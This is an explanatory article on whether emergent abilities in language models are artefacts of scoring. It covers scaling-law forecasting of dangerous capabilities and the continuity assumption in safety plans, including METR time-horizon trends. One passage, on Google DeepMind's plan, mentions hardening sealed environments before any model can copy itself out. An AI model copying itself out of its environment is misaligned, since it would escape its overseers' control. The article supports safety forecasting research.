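# The "mirage" critique of emergent abilities and whether dangerous AI capabilities can be predicted

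## What did the Stanford paper argue, and why does it matter for AI risk?

A large language model is a computer program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Models predict better when they have more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the program) and are trained on more text with more computing power. On average, they also get better at arithmetic, translation, coding and most other tasks researchers test. On some tests, though, the improvement has looked sudden. Small models and much larger ones did no better than guessing, but an even larger one could do the task. Researchers named these cases emergent abilities.

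In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), the Stanford University computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that emergent abilities seemed to appear suddenly largely because of how they were scored. They showed that the same model outputs could yield a sharp jump or a smooth climb, depending on the scoring method. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, one of the main machine-learning conferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still contrasts the 2022 definition of emergence with the Stanford reply.

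This dispute matters beyond specialists because some abilities could enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks unaided or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Smaller models give some warning of what larger ones will do if these abilities grow gradually. But if the abilities appear suddenly, a company could train and release a dangerous model before anyone had reason to look for the danger.

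### The worry

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic observed that the overall performance of language models improved regularly enough for developers to predict, while particular abilities appeared without warning. Their clearest example was three-digit addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. They compared the contrast between overall performance and particular abilities to weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on any single day. They inferred that harmful abilities absent from small models might also appear in large ones and be hard to anticipate.

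*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the definition that most later work uses. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of examples. One is Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at full size, and its developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the cause. That explanation proved wrong when Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance.

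In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, Steinhardt (2021) warned that abilities such as hacking could appear "without sufficient time to respond", and noted that institutions often need years or decades to react to a new technology. A follow-up essay by Steinhardt, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, added that emergence makes extrapolating trends a less reliable way to forecast, because trends have repeatedly broken.

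Schaeffer and colleagues raised this concern in their introduction, writing that emergent abilities suggest that "larger models might one day, without warning, acquire undesired mastery over dangerous capabilities". The worry persisted after their paper appeared. In July 2023 Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" as the first of three reasons to regulate the most advanced models, while acknowledging that researchers disputed the evidence for sudden jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, still lists the fact that "new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably" among the obstacles to managing risk. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) starts from the same difficulty and calls it a safety problem.

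### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was 0.5, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

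Loss, averaged over a large body of text, falls very regularly as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss to model size, data or computing power, and Wei and colleagues note that such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude. When people test a model on sums, however, they usually report a score instead of loss, and the choice of score matters. An all-or-nothing metric gives credit only when the whole answer is right. Exact string match, for instance, awards 1 if every character matches and 0 otherwise. A smooth metric gives partial credit. One example is token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to turn the model's answer into the correct one.

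The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues runs through three short formulas. Let N be the number of parameters in a model. Suppose that the loss per token follows a power law,

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that loss falls as N rises. (They use this form for illustration, and nothing depends on its being exactly right.) Since loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, undoing the logarithm gives the chance that the model gets a single token right:

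p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the test demands all of them. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L

The average number of wrong tokens is roughly L × (1 − p(N)), where p(N) is the chance of getting a single token right. The paper's argument depends on the difference between this number, which is proportional to the error rate, 1 − p(N), and accuracy, which is p(N) raised to the power L.

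Take a sum with a ten-digit answer, and imagine five models of increasing size.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The first model gets five digits in ten right, compared with one in ten for random guessing. But it gets a whole answer right only about once in a thousand tries, so on a test of 100 sums it will score exactly zero roughly nine times out of ten. A test cannot measure a success rate smaller than one item out of its total, a limit that Schaeffer and colleagues call its resolution. Plotted across the models, the test scores start at zero, then rise until they are nearly perfect, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from five.

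Under the formula's simplifying assumptions, anyone who knew c, α and L could also predict the model size at which accuracy would appear to jump. When accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of model size, a longer answer shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. If α were −0.5, for example, a model would need 100 times as many parameters to score as well on ten-digit answers as a smaller model does on single-digit ones.

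Schaeffer and colleagues make considerable simplifications and are frank about them. They concede in a footnote that the independence assumption is false, but defend it because the resulting curves look like the published ones. Independence could fail in addition, for example, where one wrong carry also makes the next digit wrong. In the appendix, they use an approximation that they say "would make most mathematicians cry", and they treat the error rate as constant along the answer, which they also call empirically false.

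Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation a year earlier. They warned that scoring by exact string match could make steady gains look like a jump, and they found that on six tasks the loss was already improving in small models whose scores had not yet risen. But they judged the explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a model to get a long string of tokens right.

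Schaeffer and colleagues answer with a second mechanism. The usual multiple-choice score is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the correct option and 0 if it does not. Suppose there are two options and successive models give the right one probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.51. The scores are 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, here the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the right answer, falls from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.24. Again, the abrupt jump comes from the scoring, while the models improve gradually. A third contributor is the shortage of large models to test, which leaves wide gaps at the right-hand end of the graph.

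### The three tests

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3, because the public could query it and its arithmetic was a famous case of emergence. They had four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Accuracy showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits, but the same outputs improved smoothly with model size when scored by token edit distance. The researchers then measured accuracy on many more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as the formula implies. The rescoring is the most direct evidence in the paper, because only the metric changed. However, it covers only two tasks and four models, and the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest.

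The second test covered BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers had used to document emergence. The team mostly had to work from published scores. It used an existing measure of emergence that divides the gap between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes, so one large jump among small steps gives a high value. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a separate list of cases annotated by hand by Jason Wei, the 2022 paper's lead author, more than 92% involved one of two metrics, multiple-choice grade or exact string match.

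That concentration would be weaker evidence if those two metrics were the ones testers used most. The rescoring that followed is stronger evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had access to outputs from Google's LaMDA models, and when they rescored tasks that showed a jump under multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. They also point out that with so many tasks, metrics and model families, some combinations would show a jump by chance. They could not rescore PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private, so they could not check the Word in Context result this way.

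For the last test, the researchers looked for jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One network compressed and reconstructed photographs, and its average error shrank smoothly as it grew. When the researchers instead counted the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the network seemed to acquire the skill suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several answers in a row right to score a point. A choice of metric is therefore enough to create an emergent ability, but that doesn't mean it created all the published ones.

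Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in their paper should be read as a claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. In the May 2023 preprint, they called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, but they softened this to "possibly responsible for some" in the published version. There they also discuss a rival account, in which the scaling curve has a break, and allow that "both explanations could be true", with some abilities appearing abruptly and others only seeming to.

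### From a smooth curve to a warning

Even if everything the paper claims about past tests is true, concluding that there will be warning signs before dangerous abilities appear requires four more inferences.

1. **Someone must know a smooth metric for the dangerous task beforehand.** For addition this is trivial: count the wrong digits. Breaking into a network has no answer key of that sort, and partial credit is possible only after someone has divided the job into stages and decided what each is worth. Someone must also have thought of testing for it. Ganguli and colleagues observe that whole areas of a model's competence can go unnoticed until a user happens to supply the right input.

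2. **It must be possible to extrapolate the metric to a larger model.** Schaeffer and colleagues rescored models that already existed. They did not fit a curve to the three smaller GPT-3 models and forecast the fourth, so "predictable" in their paper describes how the curve looks in hindsight. They do advise forecasters to prefer smooth metrics, but by 2024 Schaeffer, Koyejo and others were asking, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), why such forecasts had proved so hard.

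3. **The extrapolated value must yield the success rate on the whole task.** Harm usually depends on the whole task, because half an attack does not open a network. In the simplified model the conversion is just a matter of raising p to the power L, but it magnifies small errors enormously. On a task of 100 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in about 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in about 37%. A forecaster who was four percentage points out on the smooth metric would be out by a factor of sixty on the thing that matters, before even considering that real steps are not independent.

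4. **Real progress at the frontier must follow such curves closely enough for tests to give notice.** A gradual curve is of little use to a developer who moves from 6.7 billion parameters to 175 billion with nothing in between. And size is no longer the only thing changing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from further training after the main run and from extra computing power at the time of use, neither of which appears on the horizontal axis of the Stanford graphs.

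## Can smooth metrics predict a capability before it appears?

Since the mirage paper, researchers have worked on choosing smooth metrics in advance, extrapolating them to larger models and converting them into success rates. They have mostly tested these methods on exam questions and school mathematics rather than on dangerous capabilities.

### Choosing the metric in advance

Dangerous tasks are harder to score on a continuous scale than addition, where a tester can count wrong digits. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological weapons. The models of the time did not seem to help. CSET says that a continuous metric might exist for predicting how large a model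 would have to be before it did help, but that developing one "would not be straightforward". A weapons plan has no equivalent of digits to count, and a single fatal mistake may make a plan worthless even if its other nine steps are sound.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the point more generally in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). An athlete's jump height rises steadily with training, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises abruptly. Anyone who measures jump height can predict the success. But for many real tasks, especially those that need long reasoning, researchers may not know how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts until they have solved it. A developer could then predict a model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computing power cannot.

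Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that "a focus on linear metrics may be hindsight bias". On this view, people see a jump first and then look for a score that removes it. The plan cites code generation, usually scored by the share of programs that work, as a task with no straightforward alternative metric. It also mentions running the model many more times, which reveals rare successes without a new metric. Another option, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, is to forecast only on problems that every model in the comparison has solved at least once. Both methods help only with tasks that small models already sometimes complete.

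Another approach is to look inside the model for something that forms before the ability does. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Gunner Levi Howe tried this with induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. After A B C A B, a model with induction predicts C, because C came next last time. Induction relies on a simpler component, the previous-token head, which lets the model look back at the token before the current one. Howe trained 30 tiny two-layer models on an artificial language, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. In every run the previous-token head formed first, and induction followed a median of 975 training steps later, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

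Howe then froze the rule and applied it to new runs. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. The rule also raised no false alarms on runs designed so that induction could not form. But when Howe built a language in which looking at the previous token is useful for its own sake, the rule raised false alarms in all 10 runs where induction was impossible. Howe eliminated these by also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour. Changes to the training settings could also more than double the gap between the alarm and the ability, so Howe replaced the fixed interval with one proportional to the step at which the alarm was raised. Induction appears at about 1.19 times that step, and an interval based on this ratio correctly predicted when it would appear in 5 of 5 new runs.

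Researchers in this field rarely predict an ability before it appears. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey research on the inner workings of models and find that nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings comes from analyzing runs after they finished. Howe does not claim to have shown that the method works for frontier models, and gives reasons to doubt that it does. Most abilities of concern have no known precursor. A laboratory trains its largest model once, so it has no sibling runs for calibration and no runs in which the ability could not form. Changing the training recipe can also make the timing less reliable. The hindsight objection partly applies here too, since researchers learned what precedes induction by studying models that already had it.

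### Extending the curve to a larger model

Even a well-chosen smooth metric can stay flat for a long time before it starts to improve. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. On eight of their twelve datasets, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), C-Eval (its Chinese counterpart), GSM8K (math word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

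Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth metrics, the probability on the right answer and the Brier score, and the tipping point remained. The full Brier score adds up the squared errors on all the options, so a model that guesses evenly, giving each of four options a probability of 0.25, scores 0.75 (lower is better). Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were falling but were still no better than 0.75. The curve would therefore have shown smooth improvement while the models were only learning to spread probability more evenly across the options.

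A laboratory that knew the loss threshold could still use an ordinary scaling law to estimate when its next model would cross it, because scores climbed gradually after the threshold and models of different sizes did about equally well at the same loss. But it can't learn the threshold from models that all still score at chance, and it can't directly use another laboratory's figure, because loss values depend on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens. A laboratory that trains a large model once would have to test saved copies along the way, as Du and colleagues did about every 43 billion tokens. Those tests would give warning only during the run, after most of the decisions about it had been made.

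Chance also makes prediction harder. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, identical except for the random seed. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that couldn't. To check that all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created the split, the team replaced exact match with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, and still found two groups. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually, even where the most common result jumped. Someone who trained a single model at each size might therefore see a sudden jump or a fairly straight line, depending on the random seeds.

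Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues used an approximation. They took the version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last layers, and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored near zero because they failed to give answers in the required format. The other group scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The split also showed up in the loss. A model three times the size had no failing group. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the format drives the jumps on MMLU generally, which may explain part of what Du and colleagues saw. It can't explain all of their results, because GSM8K is not multiple-choice and its scores turned upwards at the same loss.

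A laboratory that trains only one model at each size may get little warning of a new ability. Suppose that 5% of training runs produce the ability at one size, 20% at the next and 80% at the one after. The laboratory's models at the two smaller sizes will both lack the ability about three times in four. It will then have little reason to think the ability is already within reach, although its third model will probably have it. A forecast for that model should be a probability, but estimating the probability takes many runs.

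It is unclear how often this happens in large models. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of training runs in which abilities generally emerged at similar stages regardless of the random seed, though a few runs differed substantially. All 30 of Howe's identically configured models learned induction, and the slowest took only about 1.3 times as long as the fastest.

### From a smooth score to success on the task

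Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergence, replied to the mirage argument in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that people want exact answers on many tasks. If a model is asked for 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer to the correct 38 than −2.591 is, but giving it partial credit is arbitrary and reveals little about whether the model can add. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could predict the exact score, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Wei also noted that some tasks still jump under scores that give partial credit. On one of them, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself has a large kink.

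Under the mirage paper's formula, even a tiny error in the smooth metric spoils the conversion. On a 100-token answer, going from 98% to 99% per token lifts the success rate from 13% to 37%. More generally, an error of δ in the per-token figure p multiplies the forecast by roughly

exp(Lδ/p)

where L is the length of the answer. For 100 tokens and an error of one percentage point, that is a factor of about 2.7. For 1,000 tokens it is more than 20,000. To forecast the success rate on the 100-token task to within a tenth of its true value, someone would need to know p to within about 0.1 percentage points.

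Multiple-choice questions don't require long answers, so they ought to be easier. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Koyejo and others showed why they are not. They tested five families of openly available models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For every question they followed the calculation that leads from the model's raw output to its score:

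1. Take the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it among everything it could have written.
2. Undo the logarithm to get the probability itself.
3. Divide by the total probability on the options offered, so that these add up to 1.
4. Give the model 1 point if the right answer has the highest share, and 0 otherwise.

At each stage, they measured how closely the score on a question tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 with log-likelihood as the score. Converting log-likelihoods back to probabilities did not change the ranking of the models. But when the probabilities were measured relative to the other answer options, only about 40% of items had a correlation above 0.75, and the share was even lower for accuracy. The other benchmarks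 showed similar patterns.

Accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose the model puts 0.4 on the right option of a four-choice question. It scores a point if it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly among the wrong options, but nothing if it puts all 0.6 on one of them. A scaling law that predicts only the probability of the right answer can't distinguish these cases. The fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions either, because the model gets a question wrong whenever any single wrong option overtakes the right one.

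The Brier score, which had made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, did not restore predictability. It also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. In the example, the score is 0.48 when the model spreads the remaining probability evenly and 0.72 when it doesn't. This finding, partly by the same researchers, considerably qualifies the earlier work. A metric can turn a jump into a smooth curve and still predict the next model's performance poorly. The team suggests forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They leave open whether this is feasible, since for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude.

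### How far ahead forecasts now reach

Averages over many tasks have long been easier to predict than single abilities. Google DeepMind's plan cites a 2024 study in which Owen predicted overall scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU for models with ten times the computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Gadre and others, also in 2024, predicted a model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within 1 point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. Neither result helps much in predicting a particular ability, and Owen found that individual tasks were often unpredictable even when the overall score was predictable.

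Newer methods do better on individual tasks. One approach doesn't assume a particular shape for the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses the training histories of public models to learn how accuracy tends to develop. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curve.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, observe that a model may recognise good steps in a solution before it can produce them. They feed a model an expert's solution and record, at each token, how highly the model ranks what the expert wrote next. From these rankings they build 80 candidate metrics, then pick the one that best predicts the later part of the training data they already have. Using the first 80,000 training steps of a 7-billion-parameter model, they predicted its accuracy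 on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computing power. This deals with part of Barak's objection, because the method requires only a worked solution, and nobody has to break the task into parts. But the forecast follows one model through its training and does not extend to larger models. The ten benchmarks were also fairly easy, and the team did not test such forecasts on hard reasoning or on tasks where a model acts on its own.

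Most forecasts also ignore the further training that developers give a model after its main run. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate how good a model can become after that training. For each benchmark, they use the scores of thousands of public models to draw a line that 98% of models with a given amount of computing power should fall below. They check the line against models from the next period, usually the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the line stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. A drop from 98% to 96% would still mean twice as many models above the line as expected. On hard mathematics, the line kept moving up, so older data understated what a given amount of computing power could achieve. The checks also stayed within the range of computing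 power that the earlier models had covered, so they do not show whether the method works at larger scales.

The longest reach belongs to another Stanford team. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle the case that matters most for warnings, where small models score almost zero and leave no trend to extend. Their solution is to make the test easier by degrees. They might show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that fail without any. In simplified form, the team fits

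accuracy = σ(aC + bH + c)

where C is the logarithm of the computing power used in training, H is the amount of help, a, b and c are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Help and computing power enter the same sum, so a small model with help behaves like a larger one without it. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

In the most impressive case, the team used models trained with at most 10^20 arithmetic operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as many. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and the forecast was still 12 points too low when the team added models trained with up to 10^22 operations. Across several model families and three sets of mathematics and exam questions,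 the team's method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary method.

This provides much of what Wei asked for in 2023, which was a forecast of the exact score made from models that can't yet do the task. But the larger models already existed, so the team was testing its method on known outcomes. The main results also leave out families in which every model scored zero without help, where a false alarm could have shown up. And the thousandfold forecast relied on a stronger model that was given the solution. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that safety teams could use such forecasts to anticipate dangerous capabilities. GSM8K comes with worked solutions, but for an attack on a computer network, someone would first have to write them.

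## What do safety plans and forecasts assume about sudden jumps?

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), relies on the assumption that general AI capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. The company calls this the approximate continuity assumption. It applies to AI progress as a whole, but nobody has yet shown that developers can forecast dangerous abilities one by one.

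The assumption lets the company work by trial and error. Its staff can test protections on current models, find the flaws as capabilities improve, and prepare only for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale. For example, they can improve misuse detection before models become good at cyberattacks, and strengthen models' sealed environments before any model can copy itself out. The company thinks it would very likely overlook some major problem if AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete.

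The company can tolerate some sudden jumps, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model should not go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step. Dealing with frequent jumps would take too many resources. A jump in one skill is tolerable because the model will usually still get stuck on the other skills that a real attack requires.

The condition on size depends on the further claim that severe harm requires complex plans and therefore reliable performance. That claim is less convincing when failed attempts have little consequence for the attacker and success is easy to check, as when searching software for flaws. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A jump from 0 to 30% would satisfy the company's condition and could still be dangerous.

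The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be. Suppose a developer wants extra security in place before any model scores 50% on a test of hacking. If its forecasts are never off by more than 5 points, it can wait until it expects the next model to score 45%. If they can be off by 20 points, it must act when the forecast is 30%, and may spend a lot guarding models that turn out to be harmless. If they can be off by 50 points, it must guard every model as if it were dangerous. Google DeepMind accepts that if progress were completely unpredictable, adequate protection would be unaffordable.

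### The evidence for continuity

Google DeepMind's case against expecting sudden jumps starts with the history of technology. In 2021, Grace and others searched for cases of extremely rapid progress and found several leaps that each equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. But they had searched extensively, and Grace judged such a leap in AI fairly unlikely. Google DeepMind argues that thousands of researchers work on many parts of the problem at once, so a breakthrough in one part either averages out or runs into a bottleneck in another. Broad measures of AI also look smooth. Ruan and others found in 2024 that three underlying factors accounted for most of the differences between models on eight benchmarks, and that the main factor rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold.

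The company says that performance on narrow tasks "almost never jumps directly from chance to >90%" in one step of scaling. Its staff searched the published work on emergence and found only a few jumps of that size. They name GPT-3's result on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4's result on Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Both jumps came with a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power, which the company describes as rare for a new model. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no more than 50 percentage points.

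A literature search can find examples of jumps, but estimating how often they happen also requires counting the tasks on which one could have occurred. Both named examples are reasoning tests, which may be a poor guide to hacking or weapons work. The point about computing power is more helpful, because it suggests that a developer who scales up in smaller steps and tests at each one would have a better chance of detecting an ability before it fully develops. The company also cites the mirage paper but does not rely on it heavily, because of the hindsight objection and because real-world harm depends on success at the whole task.

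### Smooth in size, in inputs or in time

The amount of warning a smooth curve gives depends on what its horizontal axis measures. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted performance against the number of parameters in a model. Google DeepMind assumes that progress is smooth relative to all the inputs to AI development, including researchers' work. But safety teams and lawmakers need to know how many months of warning they will have, and the company explicitly assumes nothing about the rate of progress in calendar time.

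Its reason is that AI may come to do AI research. The plan uses a simple growth model from economics to show what could happen. Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, research effort is proportional to A, and

dA/dt = kA^γ

where k is a constant and γ measures how strongly better software speeds up further improvement. If γ is 1, each doubling of A takes equally long. If γ is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Should the first take 12 months, the next ones would take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and the model would run off to infinity at 24 months. Research effort doubles whenever A does, so a graph of one against the other shows no jump at all. On a calendar, the fourth doubling would take about six weeks.

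It is uncertain whether γ exceeds 1, which happens if the returns to research effort outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Erdil and others estimated the ratio of the two at 0.83 for computer chess, which is below 1. For four other areas of software, the median estimates were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model also leaves out experiments, which need computers as well as ideas and could slow progress. Google DeepMind expects AI to speed up safety research too, so that preparation keeps pace with progress. That would help inside a laboratory, but legislatures seem unlikely to speed up in the same way.

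Progress can also be concentrated in a short period without any automation. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models after pretraining, the main training run on text. Cotra and Denain (2026), writing for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress may have been ordinary for the effort that went into it, but much of it arrived within a few months.

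### Trends that pool many tasks

The best-known forecasts of AI progress don't use per-token scores. METR's main measure, the time horizon, starts from tasks that a model either completes or fails. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. It then has the model attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with six runs at each. Finally it fits an S-shaped curve, which in simplified form is

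chance of success = σ(a − b log t)

where t is the time the task takes a person, a and b are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped function as before. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. It measures how hard a task the model can do, and has nothing to do with how long the model works.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, pools whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fit

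score = σ(α(C − D))

where α depends on how widely the questions in that benchmark vary in difficulty. This lets them compare models that never took the same tests. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Although they gave it no dates and no figures for computing power, the capability of the best models rose in a nearly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year.

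Averaging across tasks explains much of this regularity, and it can produce a smooth trend even if models don't improve gradually on any single task. Imagine 100 tasks, each with a model size below which every model fails and above which every model passes. If those sizes are evenly spread, the share of tasks passed will rise in a straight line as models grow, even though each ability appears all at once. A smooth time-horizon trend is therefore no evidence that a particular dangerous ability will improve smoothly. The mirage paper's metrics are smooth for a different reason, which is that they give partial credit within a task.

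A time horizon also does not show which tasks a model can do. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ho and colleagues found similar unevenness between companies. On a coding benchmark, their formula predicted too low a score for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Models can lag much further behind on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations in 2026, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The coding trend does not show when models will get better at such work.

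### When the trend changes pace

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon and put it at about 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3. The horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). News coverage such as Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* still cited seven months in February 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and 3.6 months means about ten times, so a planner who used the older figure while the newer one held would underestimate the time horizon by a factor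 of about three after a year.

The two figures are not strictly comparable. METR's November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and METR had already warned that its old tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

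Still, the doubling time seems more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3.

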